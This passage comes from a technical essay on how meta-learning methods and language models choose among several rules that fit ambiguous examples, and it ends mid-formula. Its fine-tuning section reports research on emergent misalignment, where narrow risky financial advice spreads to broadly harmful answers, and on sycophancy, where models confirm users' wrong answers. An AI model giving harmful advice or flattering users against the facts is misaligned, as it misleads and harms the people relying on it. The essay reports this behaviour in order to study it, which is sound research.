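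Each practice task has a support set of labelled images to learn from and a query set of further labelled images. The model adapts to the support set and then labels the query images, and training changes the model to lower its loss on them. The query set can include mixed cases, such as a smiling face marked SAD. If the support set has only aligned images and that face is labelled positive, the labels in that task follow the face and not the word. If every query set also had only aligned images, practice would not show the model which attribute people usually mean.

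### A prior from earlier tasks

Suppose a learner has practised on many such tasks, and the labels followed the face in nine out of ten and the word in the rest. It is then given a new task with only aligned images. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of the face. The learner would therefore assign a 90% probability that the smiling face marked SAD is positive, while a learner without this experience would assign 50%.

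Training on query images leads to the same figure. If a model gives this image a probability *p* of being positive in every such task, its average loss is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

This is 0.69 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.47 at 99%, with the minimum at exactly 90%.

The learner should be a little less confident when it has seen only a few tasks. If it starts by treating every share of face tasks as equally likely, and *k* of its first *n* tasks follow the face, the probability that the next one will too is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That is 83% after nine face tasks out of ten, and 89% after 90 out of 100.

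The model's 90% confidence is justified only if future tasks resemble past ones. If new users mean the word only half the time, the model is right about half of the mixed cases but still 90% confident. Its average loss on them is 1.20, worse than the 0.69 of a learner with no experience that always answers 50%. The model can't detect the change from the new support sets, because they look the same whichever rule the users have in mind.

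A separate probability for each image also doesn't show that the answers are either all right or all wrong. Given ten mixed images from one task, the face rule has a 90% chance of being right about all ten. Someone who treated the answers as independent would put that chance at 35%. The correct label for one mixed image would determine the labels of the other nine, but only a learner that keeps track of complete rules can use it this way.

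### How MAML learns its starting weights

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) is a widely used method that practises in this way. It looks for starting weights θ from which a few steps of ordinary training are enough to learn a new task. For each practice task, it takes one or more steps of size α on the support set, which gives adapted weights φ:

$$\varphi = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta, \text{support set})$$

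It then measures the loss of φ on the query set and changes θ to lower this loss, averaged over many tasks.

In the two-weight model, if both attributes have size 1, the smiling face marked SAD has the score 2*d*. Training on aligned images never changes *d*, so this score depends only on the starting weights. The random seed sets *d* in ordinary training, whereas MAML learns it from the mixed images in the query sets. If the face determines the label in nine tasks out of ten, the best starting value of *d* is about 1.1, which gives a score of 2.2 and a confidence of 90%.

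MAML returns one solution because the same steps from the same starting weights always end at the same place. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, describe this as approximately finding the single most probable set of weights. They changed the method so that it can sample several solutions.

### Sampling the starting weights

Their method, PLATIPUS, learns a probability distribution over starting weights. For each practice task, training goes through four steps:

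1. Use the query labels to shift the average starting weights towards values that suit this task, then add random noise.
2. Adapt the resulting weights to the support set, as in MAML.
3. Measure the loss on the query set.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between the distribution in step 1 and another distribution, which depends only on the support set.

Training lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty. A new task has no query labels, so the method draws starting weights from the distribution that depends only on the support set, and then adapts them. Each draw produces a separate model.

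The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one distribution often produces values to which the other gives very low probability. In the two-weight model, query labels pull *d* up in a face task and down in a word task. The aligned support set is the same in both tasks, so the distribution based on it can keep the penalty low only by covering both high and low values of *d*. If *d* is normally distributed with a mean 1.28 standard deviations above zero, one draw in ten is negative and produces a model that follows the word.

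The noise has the same variance for every task. This is harmless in the two-weight model, because training on the support set corrects a badly chosen *c* and leaves *d* unconstrained. But Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their method may estimate uncertainty less accurately when some tasks are much more ambiguous than others.

In the first test of PLATIPUS, half of the tasks were straight lines and half were sine waves, and each support set had five slightly noisy points. MAML drew one curve through the points. Ten samples from PLATIPUS gave ten curves, all lines or sine waves, which spread out where there were no points. In another test, each task was a circle on a plane, and the support set was a single point inside it. The PLATIPUS samples were roughly circular boundaries of various sizes and positions, whereas MAML gave one circle of average size.

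Disagreement between the samples can also show which labels to request. PLATIPUS started with five points in a small region and chose each extra point where its sampled curves differed most. With one to three extra points, its error fell much further than MAML's. However, MAML's extra points were chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the sampled curves to choose points is better than simply spreading them out.

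### Faces that share three attributes

The closest test to the mixed-case problem used CelebA's celebrity photographs. Each practice task used two attributes to define its classes, so that positive images had both and negative images had neither. The test tasks used ten attributes that had not defined the classes in any practice task.

A test task has a support set of five positive and five negative images. The positive images share three attributes, for example a hat, an open mouth and a young face, and any two of these are enough to classify all ten images. Since every practice task depended on two attributes, three rules fit: hat and mouth, hat and youth, or mouth and youth. Each rule has its own test set.

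For each support set, Finn and colleagues sampled 15 models and assigned each one to the test set whose labels it predicted best. Coverage is the number of test sets that receive at least one model. It is at most 3, and it is always 1 for a method that returns only one solution. Accuracy is the share of the assigned models' answers that are correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average loss |
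|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0 ± 1.8% | 1.00 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| MAML with added noise | 84.3 ± 1.6% | 1.89 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, weak penalty | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 1.59 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, strong penalty | 87.8 ± 1.0% | 1.94 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

The strong-penalty version found nearly two of the three rules with little drop in accuracy. Coverage alone is a weak measure, though, because fifteen models that answered at random would cover 2.99 test sets on average. Adding noise to MAML's gradient steps gave a coverage of 1.89, but the full method was 3.5 points more accurate than this noisy version and had a lower loss. If the loss is a natural logarithm averaged over images, a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and ordinary MAML did no better.

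The accuracy figures also depend on the test labels, which are used to choose which model to score on each rule. A user with a new ambiguous task would have 15 models but no such labels for choosing among them.

The test sets have a further weakness if their negative images, like those in practice, have neither of the two relevant attributes. A single rule that labels an image positive if it has at least two of the three attributes would then be correct on all three sets. For example, a negative image in the hat-and-mouth set has at most one attribute, youth. A learner using this rule could answer every question correctly and still have a coverage of 1. A harder test would include young people with a hat and a closed mouth, whom only the hat-and-youth rule labels positive.

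Wang, Grigsby and colleagues (2021), in *ST-MAML*, repeated the face task with a different method. It condenses the support set into a short random code, which it uses to adjust the last layer's weights and add features to the input. The spread of the code depends on the support set, so it can be wider for more ambiguous tasks. Accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 77.9% for MAML. Coverage was only 1.13, so the method found more than one rule in at most 13% of the tasks. Its accuracy can't be compared with PLATIPUS's, because MAML scored 11 points lower here than in the earlier paper.

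When predicting temperatures from ten days of weather data, the method had 39% lower squared error than MAML. Each task was one station in one year, and the station's identity was hidden. This result suggests that inferring the kind of task from a few examples is useful, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model finds several rules that fit the same examples.

### An attribute that never mattered before

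A prior learned from earlier tasks is least reliable when the new task depends on an attribute that didn't matter in any of them. Suppose the positive images in the new task also have red frames and the negative ones have blue frames. In 100 earlier tasks, the labels followed the face 90 times, the word 10 times and the frame never. Extending the earlier formula to three attributes gives the frame rule a probability of 1 in 103, or about 1%. If the labels do follow the frame, the learner will be 99% confident in the wrong label for a smiling face marked HAPPY in a blue frame.

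Further labels could correct this. One correct label for that image rules out both the face rule and the word rule. Even a learner that assumes one label in ten is wrong would need only three such images to rate the frame rule more likely than not. But this works only if the learner still encodes the frame's colour, and training on tasks where frames never mattered does not reward a network for doing so.

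Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2020) tested this difficulty in *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes*, using tasks in which the same image can have different labels. A smiling person with glasses might be a positive example of smiling in one task and of wearing glasses in the next, so the model has to infer from the support set which attribute determines the label. For CelebA, 14 attributes defined the practice tasks and 13 others defined the test tasks. The practice photographs could show the test attributes, but no practice label depended on them.

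The table gives accuracy with 20 positive and 20 negative support images. The first method averages the network's internal numbers for each class and trains on complete practice tasks.

| How the network trained | Practised attributes | New attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete practice tasks | 87.1% | 75.1% |
| Predicting the 14 practised attributes | 88.3% | 78.9% |
| Without labels | 79.5% | 80.0% |
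| Without labels, then the practised attributes | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| Predicting practised and new attributes | 87.9% | 89.2% |

The network trained without labels learned to recognise when two altered images, such as different crops, came from the same photograph. Any visible attribute can help with this, so the training favours retaining all of them. This network did worse on the practised attributes than either method that used only practice labels, but better on the new ones. The last row is an upper limit, since that network received labels for the test attributes.

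Ren and colleagues conclude that training on practice labels encourages a network to ignore attributes that aren't useful during training. The network loses only some of the information about those attributes. When the researchers trained simple decoders to read the new attributes from each network, the average AUC was 0.91 after complete practice tasks, 0.95 after training without labels, and 0.80 with random weights. Across 100 random divisions of the attributes, practice labels helped more when the practised attributes predicted the new ones, as lipstick might predict heavy make-up.

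The researchers also replaced each photograph with its true list of attributes. Given these lists, a simple classifier was right 91% of the time with five examples per class and 98% with twenty. It had no images to interpret, so much of its error with five examples probably came from choosing the wrong attributes. These tasks are ambiguous mainly because irrelevant attributes can match the classes by chance in small samples, which is why more examples helped. Training without labels can preserve information about the frame's colour, but if the frame, face and word always match, the learner still has no basis for choosing the frame.

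### Rules built from several parts

The tasks so far depend on one or two attributes from a fixed list, but people also form rules by combining simpler ideas. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of the same name that covers rules such as "there is a blue object and all the others are squares". In one illustration, a scene with two blue spheres counts as "daxy", which could mean "only blue spheres", "only spheres" or "only two objects".

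Vedantam and colleagues note that people give more weight to the more specific of two rules that fit. Bayesian reasoning supports this preference if someone picks the positive examples at random from the inputs that satisfy the rule. Suppose smiling faces are marked HAPPY and SAD equally often. Five random positive examples would all be marked HAPPY only once in 32 times under the face rule, but always under the "both" rule, which requires a smile and the word HAPPY. The choice of images then favours "both" by 32 to 1, although each rule predicts all the labels. This inference fails if the person who collected the images had no smiling faces marked SAD.

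The benchmark also includes the compositionality gap, a measure of how far new tasks go beyond the practice tasks. The gap is the difference in test scores between two ideal Bayesian learners, one that knows every possible rule and one that knows only the rules from the practice tasks. A large gap means that reusing practised rules is not enough, however well a learner weighs them, so the learner must build new rules from familiar parts. Vedantam and colleagues report that the networks they tried left substantial room for improvement.

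FewSTAB, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether few-shot image classifiers rely on shortcuts. In its tasks, a coincidental attribute matches the classes in the support images but points to the wrong class in the query images. A low score suggests that the classifier relied on that attribute. The CelebA test, by contrast, counts any of three rules as correct and measures how many of them a method can find.

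### Learning which attributes matter

Practice can teach something more general than "the face usually matters". A child who has learned that balls are round and blocks are square may also learn that names like these depend on shape. Goodman called this kind of generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. Someone who has learned it and sees one example of a new object can guess that others with the same name will share its shape, though perhaps not its colour.

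*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that people learn this way. In a 2002 study, 17-month-old children learned names for objects grouped by shape over eight weeks, then began to group completely new objects by shape too. A 2007 Bayesian model describes the inference with a number α, which the learner estimates from many categories at once. A small α means one value dominates within each category, as when nearly all balls are round. A learner that finds a small α for shape and a large one for colour can generalise from a single example of a new category.

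Cacioli then tested whether small language models acquire an overhypothesis when trained only to predict the next word. The training text consisted of sentences with invented words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The shape word, "mundi", was the same in every sentence about blickets, while the colour and texture words varied. There were 32 nouns, and the models had between 3.4 million and 25.6 million weights.

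All models preferred the correct shape word for nouns they had seen. For new nouns, their accuracy was between 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. However, the main test supports few conclusions, because the models had to choose between two shape words for a new noun without being given an example of it. Even a learner that knew shape was the relevant feature would have had to guess.

A more informative test gave the models one example of the new noun. After the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", the average rank of "sallo" as the shape of a zull improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But the average rank was almost the same, 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The example had made "sallo" more likely in general without linking it to zulls, a link that a child with a shape bias would be expected to make.

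The models may have failed because they had not learned that shape matters, or because they could not tell the new nouns apart. Cacioli found that the new nouns produced almost identical internal numbers, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent them. When Cacioli substituted the representations of familiar nouns, the internal numbers differed between nouns again. The sentences were also very uniform, and Cacioli cites 2025 work finding that transformers, the type of network used here, tend to learn shortcuts from text with little variety. In a 2023 study, a transformer that practised on many small artificial languages did acquire some human-like preferences about the meanings of new words.

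Cacioli's models are tiny by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about large language models trained on varied text. Repeating the one-example test with new nouns that the models can tell apart would help show which explanation is right.

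## Ambiguous examples given to language models

Unlike the small transformers in Cacioli's experiment, large language models train on varied text, including exercises, lists and tables that resemble small practice tasks, so they may already have learned what people are likely to mean. This matters for in-context learning, in which a user defines a task with a few labelled examples in a prompt.

A person can write an ambiguous prompt without noticing. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, imagined an employee who uses a language model to write commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. The two examples in the prompt both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both put the storage in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The examples fit both the rule "always use the Japanese region" and the rule "use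 a region that suits the name".

The researchers tried this on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. It sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example placed a person with a name of one of these origins in the Japanese region, the model was nearly always right about other names of that origin.

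### Examples as evidence about a rule

According to one theory of in-context learning, the model behaves as if it were weighing rules that it learned in training. For an input *x* and a set of examples *S*, the probability of a label *y* would be

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \sum_{r} P(y \mid x, r)\,P(r \mid S)$$

Each rule *r* gives a prediction, and the model averages these predictions with weights that follow Bayes' rule. As with the faces and words, the two examples about storage regions fit both rules, so they don't change the odds between them. The additional example fits only one rule, so nearly all the weight moves to that rule.

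Accidental matches are common in prompts because prompts are short. By the formula for chance matches, eight examples with 1,000 irrelevant coin-flip attributes would have about eight attributes that match the labels perfectly. Nobody would intend most of these as the rule (for example, whether the third word has an even number of letters), and a sensible prior gives them almost no weight. The model is more likely to pick the wrong rule when the accidental attribute is also a plausible basis for the task, as a person's name is for identifying a region.

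The theory also predicts how a model should handle a wrong example, but small models do much worse. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, prompts that required inferring a rule, such as a hidden arithmetic operator. They corrupted one example, for instance by multiplying where the others added. If a Bayesian learner starts with equal odds on the two operators and assumes that one example in ten is wrong, its odds on addition after seven examples of addition and one of multiplication would be at least 531,441 to 1.

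A single corrupted example lowered the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when prompts had eight examples. Among the answers that the corruption changed from correct to wrong, 81% of Qwen3-4B's and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's used the corrupted operator. The position of the corrupted example also affected the results, although the order of independent examples should make no difference under Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule therefore identifies the rules consistent with a prompt, but it poorly predicts how much weight these models give each one.

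### Sentences with two cues

Tamkin and colleagues built the AmbiBench benchmark to compare how people and models choose between two rules. Each sentence has two attributes, either of which could determine whether its label is X or Y.

| Example sentence | One attribute | The other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher is in the museum. | Human or animal | Indoors or outdoors |
| He is in the museum with the rabbi. | Male or female pronoun | Religious or secular leader |
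| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. | Proper or common noun | Negated or not |

In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences and a third without a label. For example, a sentence about a hawk in a canyon might be labelled X and one about a director in a museum labelled Y, while the unlabelled sentence is about a hiker in a meadow. This is a mixed case because the hiker is human like the director but outdoors like the hawk. Some prompts had an instruction that named the relevant attribute, while others replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind.

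When the instruction named the attribute, people made no mistakes on five of the six attributes. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. The other models did relatively badly, including davinci, which had 175 billion parameters but was not trained with human feedback.

When the relevant attribute wasn't named, people and many models were right about half the time. That average doesn't show whether they preferred one attribute, because the two attributes always give opposite labels for the third sentence and the researchers chose the relevant one at random. Any way of answering therefore scores 50% over the two tasks in a pair. For example, a model that always followed the location would get every location task right and every human-or-animal task wrong.

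Scores for each attribute are more informative. When negation determined the label, people were right every time, even though nothing in the prompt favoured it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. The evidence is limited, because each person saw only one prompt and probably fewer than ten people answered for each attribute. Still, the chance that eight people guessing would all be right is only 1 in 256.

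The second experiment used sequences of 20 sentences in which the two attributes varied independently. People and models predicted each label and then saw the correct one. After *n* labelled sentences, the irrelevant attribute still matches all the labels with probability 2^(1−*n*). If it does, half of all new sentences separate the two attributes, and a guess about those is wrong half the time. An ideal learner that knows the two candidates would therefore be right with probability

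$$1 - 2^{-(n+1)}$$

This is 75% after one example, 94% after three and 99.95% after ten. Tamkin and colleagues compared their results with a slightly weaker learner, which guesses until the examples fit only one rule, but every model still fell well short of it.

The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants. The researchers warn against calling this superhuman, since people may have got tired or distracted over 20 sentences. Size alone did not explain the results, because among models trained without human feedback, the 6.7-billion-weight curie did better than the larger davinci. Training with human feedback improved performance at davinci's size but worsened it at curie's.

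Tamkin and colleagues then tested whether practice with ambiguity would help. They trained davinci further on 272 ambiguous prompts built from four of the attributes and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy caught up with that of text-davinci-002 and appeared to exceed it over the first eight examples. A control version trained on similar but unambiguous prompts, in which only one attribute varied, did not improve. This fits the lesson from meta-learning that learners get better at choosing between attributes by practising on tasks that require the choice. The researchers suspect that the human feedback data also contained some ambiguous prompts, but OpenAI had not released those data.

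### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

In AmbiBench, neither attribute is a more sensible choice than the other, but people agree on the intended rule in the Hindsight Neglect task. That task comes from a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

In this task, a language model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person took it many times. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $5 and a 10% chance of losing $100 has an expected value of −$5.50, so it is a bad bet even for someone who happens to win. In every worked example in the prompt, good bets won money and bad bets lost it. The examples therefore fit two rules, judging a bet by its expected value and judging it by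 its outcome, which give opposite answers to the final question.

Hindsight Neglect has 315 questions, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answer to every question in a sample. The wording helps the workers because it makes clear that each question is about the decision, not the result. McKenzie and colleagues classify the task as a case where correctly labelled examples mislead the model. It was one of 11 winning tasks from 99 entries. On these 11 tasks, performance appeared to fall reliably as training compute increased.

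Better learning from examples could cause accuracy to fall in this way. A small model that can't extract either rule guesses and gets about half the questions right. A larger one that reliably learns the rule "did the person win?" gets nearly all of them wrong. Still larger models might calculate expected values easily and recognise what the question means. McKenzie and colleagues report that the trend reversed on several of the prize-winning tasks when researchers tested Google's larger PaLM models. We therefore can't use the decline among models of that period to predict what current ones do.

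### Which explanations newer models prefer

A model's preferences also matter when it has to state a rule. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Suppose Sally is a ragdoll, Polly is a shorthair, both breeds are cats, and both animals are cute. The single hypothesis "all cats are cute" explains why both are cute, and so does the pair "all ragdolls are cute" and "all shorthairs are cute." Only the first implies that a Siamese cat, which the observations don't include, is also cute. The actual questions used invented categories so that knowledge about real animals could not help.

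The researchers scored each answer by averaging how many times its hypotheses appear in the proofs of the observations, then dividing by the same average for the simplest explanation. In one of their examples, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, each used three times, so its average is 3. A longer explanation has five hypotheses used ten times in total, so its average is 2 and its score is 0.67. An explanation that fails to cover the observations scores zero.

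With one missing hypothesis and the simplest category structure, all the models found the simplest answer more than 80% of the time. When the structure was more complex and several hypotheses were missing, accuracy dropped, and the models often gave explanations that covered every observation but were not the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and training on problems with checkable answers helped only moderately. The models may have failed to find the simpler rules, so the results don't show a bias toward complicated ones. But a user who asks for a rule and checks it only against the observations would accept many of the more complicated answers.

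Numerical examples are also ambiguous, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. For *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for its value at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, probability distributions over functions with a setting called the kernel that determines how smooth a typical function is.

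With more examples, the models' errors came close to those of a statistical method given the right kernel. The researchers inferred the models' preferences by calculating how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. The roughest kernel fitted best, even when the true functions were smooth.

Akata and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. A rough kernel allows a wide range of values and so gives a fair probability to almost any prediction, while a smooth kernel heavily penalises small misses. The test also wrongly favoured the rough kernel when they applied it to predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. A correction removed the preference for roughness in some cases, but the models' predictions still fitted functions that vary over short distances better than functions that vary over long ones. Further training on smooth functions moved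 the preference towards smoothness.

### Narrow examples and broad behaviour

Unlike in-context learning, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Those examples may not show how far a new behaviour should extend. If every example shows a user asking about money and an assistant giving risky advice, a model could learn the narrow rule "give harmful advice about money" or the broad rule "give harmful advice". Both rules fit perfectly because every example is about money, just as every emerald observed in Goodman's riddle was examined before the cutoff date.

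Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on narrow data can produce broad misbehaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues followed with small datasets that isolate the effect. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning open models on 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice. They then asked the models 56 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

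In ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters, a later round of training lowered the share of misaligned answers by an average of 22 percentage points, so the share before that round must have averaged at least 22%. The narrow data had affected many answers, though not necessarily most.

A small model shows why some spread to other topics is to be expected. Let the score for giving harmful advice be *b* + *wt*, where *t* is a positive number for questions about money and zero for all others. The constant *b* affects every topic, while *w* affects only money. Before fine-tuning, *b* is −5 and *w* is 0, so the probability of harmful advice is 0.7% on any topic. Every training example is about money, so every gradient pushes *b* and *w* in the proportion 1 to *t*. By the time the score on money questions reaches 5, *b* has risen by

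$$\frac{10}{1+t^2}$$

Only the increase in *b* carries over to other topics.

| Size of the topic signal, *t* | Harmful advice about money | Harmful advice on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 1.8% |

To learn the purely narrow rule, the model would have to raise *w* and leave *b* unchanged, but no training example rewards it for leaving *b* unchanged. Examples of harmless answers on other topics would. As in the two-weight model of faces and words, the outcome depends on how strongly the network represents each attribute. A real language model may represent topics in ways that this calculation leaves out, so the table shows why broad behaviour can be easy to learn but can't be used to predict how often it occurs.

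Africa and Mani fine-tuned language models on about 20 arithmetic problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Whenever a user proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant confirmed it. These examples fit both the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user proposes." The fine-tuned models tended to agree with users who were wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

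### Reviews that mention ambiance

The restaurant reviews in the same study are more like the faces and words, because two attributes vary together. Africa and Mani kept positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not, and removed the rest. They fine-tuned models on 2,019 of these reviews to predict the rating. A model could learn to judge the whole review or only to check whether it mentioned ambiance. The test set had 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, such as complaints about a restaurant's ambiance.

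The researchers tested whether consistency training would remove the shortcut. This training rewards a model for agreeing with itself across rewordings, answer formats or repeated attempts, and it needs few or no human labels. In five of the seven methods tested, the model produces new labels and then trains on them. Across 173 runs, the shortcut weakened in about half and strengthened in the rest. Each of these five methods changed the average share of answers that followed the ambiance rule by less than four points. The other two methods compare the model's outputs or internal numbers on paired prompts. One raised the share by 9.5 points and the other lowered it by 13.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

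The lack of a systematic effect makes sense. A model that checks only whether a review mentions ambiance can be consistent, since rewording the request doesn't change what the review mentions. Labels the model gives to more reviews also contain no information about what the researchers intended, because both rules give the same labels when reviews follow the pattern, and the model applies the rule it already follows when they don't.

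Consistency training clearly affected the models that confirmed users' answers, but only a quarter of 174 runs reduced their sycophancy. The average sycophancy rate rose by 19.8 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed for the instruction-trained version. Training a model on its own most likely answers did not increase sycophancy, so Africa and Mani attribute the increase to how the methods select or refine answers.

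The study does not show how often models adopt the ambiance rule, because the researchers deliberately created models with known faults and excluded runs in which the fault did not appear.

### Training that selects a policy

Fine-tuning can also change which existing behaviour a model expresses. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model trained to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question was labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. After this stage of training, the model began about half its answers as Alice and the other half as Bob.

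The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. They rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. "Answer everything" and "answer A and refuse B" would earn the same reward, so this training was ambiguous about B. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on questions labelled B produced Bob instead. In each case, training had selected the character that refuses to answer questions with the other label. The model still had the ability to answer them, since both characters drew on it.

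Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised model with fixed policies, in which training changes only their weights. If $w_i$ is the weight of policy *i*, $r_i$ its average reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes the logarithm of each weight, up to a constant shared by all of them, at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Policies with less than the highest reward provably lose all their weight eventually. If several policies share the highest reward, the ratio between the larger weights and the smaller ones keeps growing, whereas Bayes' rule would leave that ratio unchanged. The table shows an example in which two policies are equally good in training and a third gets no reward. The third column gives the weights when the third policy's weight has fallen to 1%.

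| Reward in training | Weight before | Weight after reinforcement learning | Weight by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 82% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% |

In this idealisation, the policy that started with 30% approaches 100% if training continues long enough, even though it never earned more reward than the policy that started with 20%. Reinforcement learning can thus turn a mild initial preference into near certainty, much as longer training raised confidence in the two-weight model.

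A larger version had six labels and 20 characters. Each character answered questions with three of the labels and refused questions with the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model almost always chose the one character that answers all three. It got about 60% of the questions labelled A, D or F right and refused everything labelled B, C or E.

Another version labelled questions by year, and each of its characters answered questions only up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. These characters resemble Goodman's "grue" because their behaviour changes at a date. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 moved the model to a later cutoff each time, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Selecting among the built-in characters could not have raised that accuracy, because none of them answered questions from 2027, and training did not create a new character that did.

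The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is small and artificial. The effect also appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion weights, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. It was a little less complete when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in rather than in name. The experiments don't address whether ordinary language models contain comparable policies.

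### Whether a model notices that several rules fit

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether models could state the rule they were using. They gave text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 prompts with 20 labelled sentences, then asked what the withheld category was. The models sometimes named it correctly, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they struggled with the other attributes even though they predicted the labels well. The samples were small, with 10 or 20 answers for each attribute.

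When given an early version of the question, text-davinci-003 often replied that it could not answer without further context, even though only one rule almost certainly fit the 20 examples in the prompt. The same reply would have been correct after two examples. A model's statement of doubt is useful evidence only if the model makes it more often when several rules fit, and this test did not compare ambiguous prompts with unambiguous ones.

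Alice and Bob are an exception, because the researchers trained the model so that its opening words reliably show which policy it is following. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities of the two names also showed that both policies were available. Afterwards, the model chose Alice almost every time, so the probabilities did not show that the reward had left its behaviour on B unspecified.

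To look for signs of competing rules inside models, Jiao and colleagues trained simple decoders to read the operator from a model's internal numbers at each layer. When one example was corrupted, the decoders found both the correct and the corrupted operator, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The researchers also converted each layer's internal numbers into predictions about the rule. In these predictions, support for either operator appeared only in the late layers. In the last layer they report, the correct operator had a probability of 53% without corruption. With one corrupted example, its probability fell to 39%, and the corrupted operator had 22%.

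The models therefore represented both rules, and their probabilities reflected the conflict. But a corrupted example contradicts the others, whereas ambiguous examples all agree. For instance, 2 ? 2 = 4 and 0 ? 0 = 0 are correct for both addition and multiplication. If decoders found both operators in a model that had seen only such examples, the model would be representing both rules even though no example contradicted another. If they found only addition, a confident answer to 3 ? 5 would reflect the model's bias toward addition, not anything in the prompt.

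## Training several models to disagree

A decoder can find only the rules that a model has learned. To get a second rule from the same examples, developers can train several models, require each one to fit the labelled data, and add a term to the loss that makes the models give different answers on unlabelled target data. For the faces and words, the target data would be unlabelled images that include some smiling faces marked SAD. One model might then follow the face and another the word. A person can choose between them by labelling a mixed image, or keep both and treat their disagreement as a warning.

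An ordinary ensemble seldom provides this choice for images, because its members tend to follow whichever attribute is easiest to learn.

### Why disagreement is not enough

Suppose the target photographs are brighter than the labelled ones. A second model could classify dark photographs by the face, as the first does, and reverse its answer on bright ones. It would fit every label and contradict the first model on every target image without learning anything about the word. Lee and colleagues make this point with a model and its "adversary", which relies on the same attribute but gives the opposite answer on every target input.

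Their method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), therefore makes the models' answers statistically independent. Two models are independent if knowing one model's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. The measure is mutual information, applied here to the answers of two models:

$$I = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

$P(u,v)$ is the share of target images that get label *u* from the first model and *v* from the second. If each model labels half of the images positive, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the second model always gives the opposite label to the first, and also when it always gives the same label. The mutual information between the face rule and the word rule is zero if all four combinations of face and word are equally common. Training lowers the sum of the ordinary loss on the labelled data and the mutual information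 on the target data.

A model that labels every target image positive is also independent of any other model. To discourage this, DivDis has an optional third term that keeps each model's share of positive answers close to an expected share, such as the share in the labelled data. The models are "heads", separate final layers on one shared network, so a training step takes about twice as much computation as usual however many heads there are.

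### Maximal and selective disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT at about the same time. It trains a first model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the labels and contradict the first on the target data. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities of a positive label, the extra term for each target image is

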